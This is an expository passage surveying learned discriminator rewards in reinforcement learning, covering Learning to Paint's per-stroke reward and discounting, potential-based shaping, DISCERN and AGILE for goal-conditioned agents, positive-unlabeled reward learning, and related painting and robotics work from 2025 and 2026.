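Painting systems still use discriminators, but the discriminator can have a smaller role. *Look, Compare and Draw* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an oil-painting network with a Wasserstein discriminator. The renderer is differentiable, so the discriminator serves as a loss rather than a reward. The network also learns from the pixel error and from the correct strokes, which are known because the training targets are made of random strokes.

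## Learning to Paint and reward for each stroke

SPIRAL's agent received its only reward at the end of the episode, which made it hard to learn which strokes had helped. In *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang, Heng and Zhou instead rewarded their agent after every decision with the change in the discriminator's score. The agent, usually called Learning to Paint, copies photographs with hundreds of strokes, and researchers still compare new painting systems with it.

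As in pix2pix, the discriminator has a PatchGAN-like network and takes a canvas and its target as input. It trains with a Wasserstein objective and gradient penalty, and each real pair is the target image paired with itself, as in SPIRAL. The policy receives the canvas, the target and the step number, and outputs five curved strokes at a time, so a 200-stroke painting takes 40 steps. Each stroke has 13 continuous parameters: six for the curve's three control points, four for the thickness and transparency at its two ends, and three for colour.

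### The change in score as a reward

Let x be the target and cₜ the canvas before decision t. The reward for that decision is

rₜ = D(x, cₜ₊₁) − D(x, cₜ)

Suppose that the discriminator is fixed and that future rewards count in full. Over n decisions, every intermediate score then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum is

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ = D(x, cₙ) − D(x, c₀)

The first canvas is blank and the agent can't change its score, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising the final score. The agent has the same goal as SPIRAL's, but it gets feedback after each stroke. It can't gain by spoiling an area and repainting it, because it loses as much reward for the damage as it gets for the repair. The arbitrary zero point of a Wasserstein discriminator also cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

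This reward requires a discriminator that can rank unfinished canvases. An ordinary discriminator might score a blank canvas at 0.001 and a rough outline at 0.002. The agent's reward for the outline would be only 0.001, even though the log-odds had risen by 0.69. A Wasserstein discriminator's scores have no lower bound.

### What discounting changes

Huang and colleagues discount rewards by 0.95 per stroke, or 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 per decision, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel. The table compares two paintings that start and end with the same scores.

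| | Fast start | Slow start |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | −10, −6, −3, −2 | −10, −9, −7, −2 |
| Rewards | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Undiscounted sum | 8 | 8 |
| Discounted return | 4 + 0.774 × 3 + 0.599 × 1 = 6.92 | 1 + 0.774 × 2 + 0.599 × 5 = 5.54 |

The agent tends to improve the canvas early, even if this makes the final painting worse. Scores of −10, −4, −3 and −3 give a return of 6.77, which is higher than the return from the slow start, although the finished painting scores one point lower.

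Huang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with planning over hundreds of strokes. The discount makes this doubtful, since a reward 50 strokes away counts only about 8% as much as an immediate one. The agent tends to paint from coarse to fine, which suits such a discount because broad areas of colour usually bring the largest gains.

### How the reward differs from potential-based shaping

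Paying an agent for progress is an old idea. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when a designer can add a guiding reward to a task without changing which policies are optimal. Their answer is potential-based shaping, in which the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. In a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of an agent that collected its extra reward by driving in circles.

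With the discriminator's score as Φ, Learning to Paint's reward resembles F but differs from it in two ways. Shaping adds F to a task's existing reward, whereas here the change in score is the entire reward. And the new score isn't multiplied by γ. The effect of the missing γ shows when the reward is split in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is F. The rest gives the agent a reward equal to 22.6% of each new canvas's score, which is why early improvements are worth more. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewards based on the potential itself with rewards based on its improvement. With a discount of 0.774, Learning to Paint's reward combines the two.

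If the agent received F alone, the discounted sum would be γⁿΦ(cₙ) − Φ(c₀). Both paintings in the table would return 9.07, so the agent would have no reason to hurry. But F alone would be nearly useless as a reward, because γⁿ is about 0.00004 after 40 decisions and the agent would receive almost the same return whatever it painted. The theorem guarantees that adding F to an existing task's reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, but Learning to Paint has no other reward to add it to.

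### When the discriminator keeps changing

The scores cancel only if the same version of the discriminator scores each canvas both as the result of one decision and as the starting point of the next. A co-trained discriminator may change between the two scorings. Suppose an earlier and a later version score three canvases as follows.

| | Blank | Halfway | Finished | Finished minus blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
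| Earlier version | −10 | −6 | −4 | 6 |
| Later version | −11 | −8 | −5 | 6 |

Each version alone gives a total of 6. If the first reward comes from the earlier version and the second from the later one, the total is 4 + 3 = 7. The extra point comes from the later version lowering the halfway canvas's score more than the other canvases' scores, not from anything the agent painted. If it had lowered every score by the same amount, the total would still have been 6.

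In Learning to Paint, this problem mainly affects the value network. The network learned partly from earlier discriminators' scores, so its predictions may not fit the current discriminator.

Huang and colleagues reduce the problem with a method from DDPG, the reinforcement learning algorithm they build on. DDPG keeps a copy of the policy and of the value network, and after each update moves each copy's weights slightly towards those of the trained network. Huang and colleagues do the same for the discriminator. The copy's scores change slowly, which gives the value network time to adjust, but they still change over a long training run. Huang and colleagues say the copy makes training more stable, but report no comparison without it.

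Because the discriminator changes during training, the agent's return is also a poor measure of its progress. As the discriminator learns to detect finer errors, the same painting can receive a lower reward than before, so returns can fall while the paintings improve. Measuring progress across training requires a fixed standard, such as the pixel distance between paintings and targets on test images, which Huang and colleagues plot.

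### A renderer that passes gradients

Huang and colleagues render strokes with a neural network instead of a paint program like SPIRAL's, which gives no gradients. The network takes a stroke's parameters and outputs a picture of the stroke. Training it on random strokes drawn by ordinary graphics software took 5 to 15 hours for each type of stroke. Different agents can then share the trained network.

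The policy learns to maximise the immediate reward plus the value network's prediction for the new canvas. Because the renderer is differentiable, the gradient of the discriminator's score can pass through the canvas and the stroke parameters to the policy's weights. The old canvas's score, D(x, cₜ), doesn't depend on the current decision, so this gradient comes only from the new canvas's score, D(x, cₜ₊₁). A pix2pix generator would get the same gradient from a Wasserstein discriminator.

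The discriminator therefore acts as a loss for the next five strokes. It acts as a reward for later strokes, because the value network learns from the scores as plain numbers. Subtracting the old score matters only for these later strokes.

In ordinary DDPG, the policy's gradient comes entirely from the value network, which has to learn from experience what each stroke does to the canvas. Huang and colleagues call this version model-free and their own model-based, because theirs has an explicit model of the canvas.

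### Results, and what the discriminator contributed

Learning to Paint almost perfectly reproduced handwritten digits with 5 strokes and photographed house numbers with 40. With 200 strokes, its CelebA portraits closely resembled the photographs but lost some detail. On varied ImageNet photographs, 400 strokes captured outlines and colours but not all textures. Training on either CelebA or ImageNet took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

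Huang and colleagues made four comparisons on CelebA that bear on the source of these results.

| Compared with | Learning to Paint's pixel distance | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, both with 20 opaque strokes | a third | renderer, learning algorithm, stroke parameters, timing of reward |
| Ordinary DDPG | a twentieth | gradients through the renderer |
| DDPG with patch-level rewards | a fifth | gradients through the renderer |
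| The same agent with a pixel-distance reward | lower | the reward |

The first three gains can't be attributed to the discriminator, because SPIRAL used the same kind and the comparisons with DDPG test the renderer. The patch-level version gives the value network a separate reward for each part of the picture, which helped a great deal but didn't make up for the missing gradients.

Huang and colleagues believe that rewarding each decision contributed to the gain over SPIRAL. They may be right, but they didn't train their own agent with a reward only at the end for comparison. Better evidence comes from SPIRAL++, whose agents wasted most of their early strokes until Mellor and colleagues introduced a reward for the change in score.

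Only the last comparison isolates the discriminator's effect. Agents trained on its score made paintings with richer textures, and these were closer to the test photographs in pixel distance than paintings by agents trained to reduce that distance. SPIRAL had shown the same surprising pattern, but its pixel reward had often failed outright. Huang and colleagues, whose agents were trained with gradients from the renderer, fault the pixel-reward paintings only for being less vivid. SPIRAL's trouble with pixel rewards therefore probably came partly from the difficulty of searching without gradients.

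### Which strokes come first

The discriminator's advantage over pixel rewards shrank when the brush became more realistic. In *Content Masked Loss*, Schaldenbrand and Oh (2021) adapted Learning to Paint for a robot arm with a single brush. The strokes were opaque, with a fixed width of 5% of the canvas and a length of at most half the canvas. They trained agents with five rewards, including the discriminator's score and squared pixel error. FID ranged only from 240 to 243, and no reward was best on both FID and Inception score. These measures suit photographs better than paintings, so they may miss differences that people would see.

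Schaldenbrand and Oh objected mainly to the order of the strokes. A human painter usually blocks in the subject early, but with Learning to Paint the subject often isn't clear until the last strokes. Neither the discriminator nor pixel distance gives extra weight to the parts that make a subject recognisable.

They first tried rewarding the agent for making the canvas's VGG-16 features similar to the target's. VGG-16 is an image-recognition network trained on photographs. The agent learned to leave the canvas blank. VGG-16's features for sparse canvases looked random, and even a painting very close to its target had quite different features from the photograph. A frozen network avoids the problem of scoring that changes during training, but its scores may be uninformative for pictures unlike its training data.

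They solved this by applying VGG-16 only to the target. They averaged one layer's features into a map of important regions, such as the eyes and mouth, and multiplied the pixel error by this map. The agent's reward for each decision was the resulting drop in the weighted error.

In a study, 332 online workers viewed sets of five paintings, one from each agent after the same number of strokes, and chose the painting in each set that looked most like a face. Adding the map to a clipped absolute error made the paintings more face-like between 30 and 200 strokes. Adding it to the squared error made no significant difference, perhaps because the agents started from a white canvas and squared error favours dark paint. Discounting probably matters too, because without it an agent would receive the same total reward for painting the eyes first or last if the finished painting was the same.

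*Combining Semantic Guidance and Deep Reinforcement Learning For Generating Human Level Paintings* (2020) pursues the same aim by treating foreground and background separately. When its agent painted a car, it finished the overall structure before colouring the tail-light.

### A discriminator against repeated strokes

In *Stroke-based Neural Painting and Stylization with Dynamically Predicted Painting Region*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected to the identity pairs. A discriminator can tell them from fake pairs by checking whether the two images are the same, so it doesn't need to remember what the agent has painted. Hu and colleagues argue that it may therefore fail to penalise an agent for repeating strokes.

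Their own discriminator receives only the canvas. It serves as a loss alongside the pixel error, which ties the painting to its target. They also tested a version whose "real" examples were random noise, so its score could measure neither realism nor fit to the target. The table gives the pixel error on ImageNet, where lower is better.

| System | 1,000 strokes | 5,000 strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, no discriminator | 0.0241 | 0.0239 |
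| Hu and colleagues, noise as real examples | 0.0072 | 0.0049 |
| Hu and colleagues, full system | 0.0068 | 0.0046 |
| Hu and colleagues, uniform blocks | 0.0071 | 0.0058 |
| Learning to Paint, uniform blocks | 0.0076 | 0.0061 |

Without a discriminator, the network kept painting the same large strokes. When the discriminator was given noise as its real examples, the network did nearly as well as the full system. Hu and colleagues conclude that the discriminator mainly penalises canvases like those it has already seen. If this plausible reading is right, a discriminator can greatly reduce pixel error without measuring how well the canvas matches the target.

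Their evidence against identity pairs is weaker. They didn't try identity pairs in their own system, and much of its lead over Learning to Paint comes from a second network that chooses which region to paint next. When both systems divide the picture into uniform blocks, the difference is small.

At each step, the region-choosing network receives a reward equal to the fall in d, the relative pixel error. Because these falls become tiny near the end of a painting, Hu and colleagues multiply the reward by a larger factor once d is 0.005 or less. This lowered the error at 1,000 strokes from 0.0099 to 0.0068, but the rewards no longer sum to zero when the error falls and then returns to its earlier value. If the factor rose from 1 to 2, for example, going from 0.006 to 0.004 would earn 0.004, and going back would lose only 0.002. The agent probably can't exploit this much, since it only chooses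 regions and a separate, fixed network paints them to match the target.

The oil painter in *Look, Compare and Draw* doesn't condition its discriminator on the target either. Liu and colleagues found that removing the discriminator raised the average pixel error from 0.057 to 0.066 with 500 strokes and from 0.046 to 0.052 with 5,000. The effect was much smaller than the one Hu and colleagues saw, perhaps because Liu's network also learns from the correct strokes. In both systems, as in pix2pix with L1 loss, the discriminator is useful without the condition because another loss supplies the target.

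In that comparison, Learning to Paint had a pixel error of 0.055 with 1,000 strokes, equal to the new system's, and with 5,000 strokes its error was slightly lower, at 0.045. But it took 50 hours to train, compared with 10 for the new system, and its error on a perceptual measure was higher.

### Painting systems of 2025 and 2026

With a differentiable renderer, a painting model may need neither a discriminator nor reinforcement learning. *Differentiable Stroke Planning with Dual Parameterization for Efficient and High-Fidelity Painting Creation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits strokes to each picture separately by alternating between two stages. A search places new strokes where the pixel error is high, and gradient descent then adjusts all the strokes together. The search helps strokes escape flat regions of the pixel loss.

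With 16,000 strokes on high-resolution photographs, their method reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.2 decibels, compared with 27.2 for Learning to Paint, which means its squared error was about a third as large. It was also faster, taking 88 seconds per picture against 168, although Learning to Paint was trained at only 128 × 128 pixels and has to paint large pictures in blocks. *Birth of a Painting* (2025) also fits strokes through a differentiable renderer, and adds a second renderer for smudging and blending the paint.

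Real paint is harder to model. *IMPASTO* (2026) describes a robot that learns from its own practice strokes to predict how the canvas will change, and uses these predictions to plan several strokes ahead. The robot's predictive model plays the same role as the neural renderer in Learning to Paint, but its training examples come from a physical brush.

In *Pictura*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of training to generating pictures from text. Their network turns a caption and random noise into 256 strokes in a single pass, and learns only from the pixel error passed back through the renderer. On captions from its 1,000 training photographs, it reached 19.1 decibels, against 12.0 for a diffusion model of similar size that produced pixels. A network that predicted pixels directly by regression reached 25.2, but Zheng and colleagues found that it ignored the noise and recalled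 the photograph for each caption. The test shows that such training works with strokes, but gives little evidence of how the network would handle captions it hasn't seen.

Rewards for intermediate canvases remain useful when a language model writes the drawing commands. In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to draw an object part by part. After each part, they used DreamSim, a frozen network that measures visual similarity, to score the canvas against a reference sketch containing the same parts. They then compared this score with those of other attempts at the same stage.

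Their method rewards the similarity itself rather than the change in similarity. If an attempt begins with a badly drawn body, a well-drawn tail may still receive a low reward because the body remains on the canvas. Rewarding the change would better separate the tail's quality from the body's. The method also needs a reference for every stage, whereas Learning to Paint needs only the finished target.

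Some painting models have no target image. *PaintCopilot* (2026) predicts an artist's next strokes from the current canvas and the earlier strokes, and leaves the final picture open, so progress towards a target can't serve as its reward.

Learning to Paint is now also used as a teacher for general-purpose models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Paint What You See*, asked 25 multimodal models to copy pictures one stroke at a time, looking at the canvas after each. They scored the copies from 0 to 1 on structure, colour and edges.

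| Painter | Similarity | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Blank canvas | 0.446 | 0 |
| Canvas filled with the target's average colour | 0.534 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 25 models | 0.535 | 0.053 |
| Learning to Paint, similar number of strokes | 0.665 | 0.281 |
| Learning to Paint, 250 strokes | 0.715 | 0.563 |

The leading models made most of their progress in the first tenth of the episode, then stopped improving or made the picture worse. Liu, Chen and their coauthors used Learning to Paint to produce 440,000 examples of a canvas and its next stroke, and trained a model with 9 billion parameters to imitate them. The model's similarity score rose from 0.432 to 0.459, still far below that of Learning to Paint. Most of the gain came from examples of the first 50 strokes, and adding examples of later strokes raised the score by only 0.003.

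## DISCERN, AGILE and goals given as images or instructions

A painting agent can change every part of its canvas, so it could in principle reproduce its target. In a video game, the agent controls one figure while other objects move on their own. If its goal is a screenshot, it can put its figure in the right place but can rarely make the rest of the screen match. A useful reward must not depend on differences the agent can't remove.

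*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) compared two learned rewards for this task. One came from a Wasserstein discriminator trained on identity pairs, like SPIRAL's. The other came from DISCERN, the paper's own system, in which a second network is trained to identify the agent's goal from its final screen. In two Atari games, DISCERN's agents reached a large fraction of their goals, while agents trained with the discriminator's reward never learned to reach theirs reliably.

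### Guessing the goal from the final screen

DISCERN stores 1,024 screens from the agent's past and draws each goal from them at random. Given a goal, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, 50 in the Atari games, and receives a reward only at the end. The second network then uses the final screen to pick the goal from five candidates, four of which are decoys from the same store. Unlike a generator and its discriminator, the two networks cooperate, because both do well when the guess is right.

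Formally, they maximise the mutual information between the goal g and the final screen s, which measures how much the screen reveals about the goal:

I(g, s) = H(g) + E[log p(g|s)]

The entropy of the goals, H(g), depends on neither network, so DISCERN leaves it out. The true p(g|s) is unknown, but replacing it with any estimate q(g|s) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and DISCERN trains both networks to raise that bound.

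To compute q, the second network turns each image into an embedding e, a list of 32 numbers scaled to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With d₁ to d₄ for the decoys, the estimated probability that g was the goal is a softmax:

q(g|s) = exp(5 e(s)·e(g)) / [exp(5 e(s)·e(g)) + Σₖ exp(5 e(s)·e(dₖ))]

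The decoys do the work of mismatched pairs, since they show the network a screen next to goals that the agent wasn't pursuing.

The agent's reward is max(0, e(s)·e(g)), the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that this worked better than log q, which depends on which decoys are drawn. Suppose a final screen has a similarity of 0.9 to its goal and 0 to every decoy. Then q is 0.96 and log q is −0.04. If the agent does the same thing but one decoy happens to be as similar to the screen as the goal is, q drops to 0.49 and log q to −0.71, while the cosine reward stays at 0.9.

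DISCERN also relabels goals, a technique known as hindsight experience replay. In a quarter of episodes, it replaces the goal with one of the last three frames and sets the reward to 1, as if the agent had been aiming for that frame. This gives the policy examples of success while it still misses most of its goals. Relabelling also teaches the second network to give similar embeddings to frames close in time. With relabelling but no learned reward, the agent reached 12% of goals in the game Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as random play. With the learned reward but no relabelling, it did no better, reaching 11.4% and 8%.

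### Fish that the player can't move

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. Write c for the submarine's position and u for the positions of the fish, and suppose that the fish move in the same way whatever the goal. Bayes' rule then gives

p(g|c, u) ∝ p(g) p(c|g) p(u)

The last factor is the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels, and the best guess depends only on the submarine. DISCERN's agent did learn to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish.

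Identity pairs have the opposite effect. The fish match perfectly in every real pair and almost never in a fake one, so a discriminator can tell real pairs from fake ones by the fish alone, and nothing in its training teaches it to ignore them. As with SPIRAL, an optimal Wasserstein discriminator would score the agent's screens by the negative of their pixel distance to the goal. Suppose the submarine covers 40 pixels and the fish cover 200, and each differs from the plain background by 1.

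| Final screen | Pixels that differ | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine right, fish all elsewhere | 400 | 20.0 |
| Submarine wrong, fish all elsewhere | 480 | 21.9 |
| Submarine wrong, a quarter of the fish area overlaps | 380 | 19.5 |

Putting the submarine in the right place gains 1.9 points, and a lucky arrangement of fish gains more. The luck averages out over many episodes, so this reward still favours the right position. But the agent has to detect a small effect in a lot of noise, and that effect disappears if the discriminator saturates on the fish.

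### DISCERN against three other rewards

Warde-Farley and colleagues gave the same policy design, with the same relabelling, three other rewards:

- The conditional Wasserstein discriminator scored the final screen together with the goal.
- An autoencoder learned its embedding by reconstructing the policy's image features instead of by guessing goals.
- A pixel reward fell with the squared distance between the two images, at a rate tuned for each environment.

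In the Atari games, a goal counted as reached if the player's figure ended within 10% of the playable area of its goal position, both horizontally and vertically. None of the three alternatives learned to reach goals reliably in either game. Warde-Farley and colleagues suspect that these rewards are "too closely tied to visual similarity", but they didn't test this.

The explanation from identity pairs fits Seaquest well, but it probably explains less in Montezuma's Revenge, where fewer objects move. The small size of the figure may matter more there, because pixel distance barely changes until the figure overlaps its position in the goal image.

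A difference in features also confounds the comparison. The Wasserstein discriminator learned from raw pixels with its own convolutional network, while DISCERN's second network reused the policy's features, which may already emphasise what the agent controls. Those features can't be the whole explanation, since the autoencoder also used them and failed in both games, but nobody tested identity pairs with them. The scale of the rewards may also have put the Wasserstein discriminator at a disadvantage. Relabelled episodes earn a reward of exactly 1, which suits a cosine similarity but may be far too large or too small beside the discriminator's unbounded scores.

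The results were closer on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested each method on 100 goal images with 20 trials per goal, and repeated the training five times. A trial succeeded if every controllable quantity, such as a joint angle, differed from its goal value by no more than 10% of its range. DISCERN led on several tasks but not all, and every method failed on the manipulator, a jointed arm with a gripper. Little in these scenes moves on its own, so the narrower gap roughly fits the fish explanation.

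DISCERN can also ignore too much. On cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, it matched the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole. The autoencoder matched both when the pole hung down and neither when it pointed up. The second network may be able to pick the right goal out of five from the cart's position alone, in which case training would do little to make it encode the pole. Reaching the exact goal always gives the maximum reward, because any image has a similarity of 1 to itself, but other screens can give nearly as much. In a 3D maze, the agent matched the walls and horizon in the goal image without reaching the place it showed.

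A task can depend on something the agent can't influence. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) gives the example of an arm that has to reach a randomly placed target. The arm's actions don't affect the target, so learned representations often encode its position poorly, even though that position determines the reward. The paper's method requires the representation to keep whatever predicts reward, but DISCERN can't do the same because it has no outside reward.

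### Counting steps instead of pixels

Identity pairs can work when the discriminator measures distance in time steps. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Wasserstein discriminator with SPIRAL's objective, using the states that the agent visits in place of finished pictures. They changed only the limit on the discriminator's slope, replacing the usual gradient penalty with a penalty when the score changes by more than 1 between consecutive time steps. A state's score can then be lower than the goal's by at most the number of steps needed to reach the goal, and with the best discriminator the gap equals that number.

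The difference matters when there are walls. In one test, the goal was inside a room and the agent had to walk around the room to find the door. An agent trained with the new reward learned the route quickly. Agents trained with the alternatives, including a reward based on straight-line distance, never reached the goal, even with up to five times as much practice. On three of four simulated robot-arm tasks, again with relabelled goals, the learned reward worked about as well as the true distance. On the fourth, in which the arm hits an object that has to slide to its target, no dense reward helped much. A version of GAIL that treated relabelled episodes as expert data matched the new reward on the sliding task and did worse on the others.

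FAIRL, another adversarial method, failed on all four arm tasks. Durugkar and colleagues suspect that its positive reward near the goal caused what amounts to survival bias. FAIRL caught up once they made the reward always negative.

These discriminators received only the coordinates that defined the goal, such as the object's position, so every difference they could detect was relevant to the goal. The results suggest that identity pairs are sound under that condition. They don't show that counting steps would work from screenshots, and it probably wouldn't in Seaquest, where an agent could play for a very long time before the fish returned to their positions in the goal image.

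### AGILE and its examples of success

An instruction such as "put a red circle above a blue square" has many correct outcomes, so there is no single image to pair with itself. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to follow such instructions in a 5 × 5 grid of coloured blocks. In its system, AGILE, a real pair is an instruction c and an image of a state s that satisfies it, taken from a fixed set of examples. A fake pair is an instruction and any state the agent visited while trying to follow it. At each step the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

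The discriminator learns from the examples which details can vary between correct states, whereas an identity pair allows no variation. For example, a spare green triangle is in the corner in one correct state and in the middle in another, so the discriminator can't use its position to tell real pairs from fake.

AGILE's discriminator learned to use the instruction, although AGILE uses no mismatched pairs. Bahdanau and colleagues held back a tenth of the instructions during training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. Learning to do so was easier than it was for pix2pix because the same program draws both the examples and the agent's states, and because an agent that carries blocks around produces many states that would satisfy some other instruction.

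### When successes count as failures

During training, AGILE labels every state the agent visits as fake. These labels are nearly all correct at first, but a good agent spends much of its time in states that satisfy the instruction. Suppose an instruction has 20 correct states, each making up 5% of the examples, and the agent learns to reach one of them. The discriminator's optimal score for that state is 0.05/(0.05 + b), where b is the share of the agent's time spent there.

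| Agent's time in the correct state | 1% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent succeeds too often, it loses its reward for succeeding. Bahdanau and colleagues observed that the discriminator becomes less accurate as the policy improves, and that the policy then gets worse.

Their remedy is to rank the agent's states by score before each update, discard the highest as probable successes, and train only on the rest. In the example, the correct state scores only 0.09, but the wrong states score lower, so it is discarded and its score recovers. The method relies on the ranking, so the scores themselves don't need to be accurate. Its drawback is that it can also discard near misses, which score highly too and are the most informative failures to train on.

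With the best setting, which discarded 75% of the agent's states, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on a task with 990 possible instructions about the relative positions of objects. The same learning algorithm with the true reward learned more slowly, and reached 99.9% only when it was also trained to predict rewards. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the discriminator's early mistakes helped, because its initial false-positive rate of 20% to 50% made rewards easier to find at first and harder later. When they discarded fewer states, the agent improved faster at first, but its performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

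The examples are the main cost. AGILE needed about 130,000 of them for its best result, and with 8,000 it reached 60%.

Bahdanau and colleagues then tried a task without writing a reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle. The 36 instructions had about 390 million correct states, of which the discriminator saw 100,000. They judged 200 final states by eye and counted 58% as correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where the four blocks of the wrong colour got in the way. Bahdanau and colleagues took these figures from the best of ten training runs, which they chose by the reward from each run's own discriminator.

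A frozen discriminator was still useful after the environment changed, because the instructions still meant the same thing. When Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, the agent's success rate on the affected instructions fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further against the frozen discriminator raised the rate to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss with no new examples.

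### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

Discarding a fixed share of the agent's states is a rule of thumb. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) address the problem more generally and apply their method to GAIL. They treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes, in proportion η, and failures, in proportion 1 − η, and use the expert's demonstrations as examples of success.

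The discriminator should learn from failures, which nobody has labelled. But the average loss over the mixture is the sum of the losses on its two parts, so subtracting the successes leaves the failures:

(1 − η) E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

The discriminator then minimises

η E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

The second term estimates a loss on failures. This loss can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. Taking the maximum, with a small β of zero or more, removes the benefit of doing so.

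If we ignore the maximum and set the derivative to zero, the optimal score is η p_expert(s)/p_agent(s). If the agent's successes are distributed like the expert's, this is the probability that state s is a success. The table shows the resulting scores for a state that occurs only in successes.

| Agent's actual success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminator | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
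| Positive-unlabeled, correct η | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive-unlabeled, η fixed at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

If η is set correctly, to the agent's own success rate, the score for a success stays at 1 as the agent improves. But that rate is unknown and rises during training. Xu and Denil acknowledge this and keep η fixed. On their lifting task, 0.5 worked best. With lower values the discriminator classified everything as failure, and with higher values as success.

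Their tests used a simulated walker and robot arm, with discriminators that received camera images. Every method learned to walk. GAIL failed to lift an object unless its training images were heavily distorted. Agents trained with the new loss learned to lift faster than GAIL did with that distortion, and they came close to the expert's performance. When stacking two cubes, they fell short of the expert but did far better than GAIL, whose discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps.

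Xu and Denil also tracked how the discriminators classified held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of these while still accepting all of its training demonstrations, which indicates that it had memorised the training set. Xu and Denil's discriminator accepted both throughout. By the end, it also classified about half of the agent's states as successes, matching η, which they take as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the optimal score averages to η over the agent's states whatever the true success rate is.

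In another experiment, similar to the problem of the fish, they gave the irrelevant objects on the table different shapes in the demonstrations and in the agent's environment, so a discriminator could tell the two apart without using any information about the task. The new loss still did better than GAIL.

The method assumes that the agent succeeds in the same variety of ways as the expert. In the example with 20 correct states, the agent spends half its time in one of them, so η is 0.5 and the optimal score is 0.5 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.05. This is even lower than the standard discriminator's 0.09, and AGILE's ranking would handle the case better. A real network may avoid the problem if it gives similar scores to all the correct states.

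*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same loss to recorded data and also fixes η at 0.5. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies positive-unlabeled learning to agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data.

### Sorting the agent's episodes by outcome

The labelling problem disappears if the agent is told whether each episode succeeded. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a discriminator on the agent's own episodes, with successful ones as real examples and unsuccessful ones as fakes. At each step the agent receives the discriminator's log-odds, clipped and scaled, plus 1 when it completes the task. Each new success is added to the real examples. Tsao and colleagues prove that adding the discriminator's reward doesn't change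 which policies are best if the environment is deterministic and the estimates come from counting visits. Neither condition holds exactly with a neural network and a real robot.

They compared this with a variant of GAIL that received the same reward for success. The variant's real examples were a fixed set of successes from before training, and its fakes were all of the agent's later episodes, whether or not they succeeded. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, their method learned faster than this variant and the other rewards they tried, and it ended with a higher success rate, above 80%. On three tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, it reached about 90%, while the others did not improve the policy.

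On two simpler tasks, where the agent started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, ordinary GAIL did just as well. Tsao and colleagues point out that such an agent has no successes at first, so labelling all its episodes as failures is accurate for a while. In the kitchen tasks, the agent started from a pretrained policy that sometimes succeeded, so labelling every episode a failure was wrong from the start.

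The GAIL variant differed in two ways: it never added real examples, and it counted successes as fakes. In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of the second difference, Tsao and colleagues mixed successful episodes into the fakes on one of the simpler tasks. The more they added, the more slowly the agent learned, which supports AGILE's diagnosis that successes among the fakes hold back learning. However, their method needs a success signal, which a person had to supply in the real-robot tests. Much of the reason for learning a reward was to avoid needing such a signal.

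Without such a signal, a discriminator may learn something other than success, and its accuracy won't show this. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game, the accuracy of GAIL's discriminator stayed at a seemingly healthy 55% to 60%, but the agent played poorly. The discriminator may have told expert from agent by the size of their movements alone. *TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy to imitate a larger teacher policy, states that its discriminator's reward measures likeness to the teacher rather than success at the task.

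### Goal rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses discriminators that receive the goal, often combined with other techniques. *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (Goal-SAGAIL) for Multi-goal Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2025) builds on a method that combines the discriminator's score with a plain reward for reaching the goal. *Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* (2025) trains a soft robot arm on the score of a discriminator that receives the state, action and goal, and relabels goals for both the policy and the demonstrations.

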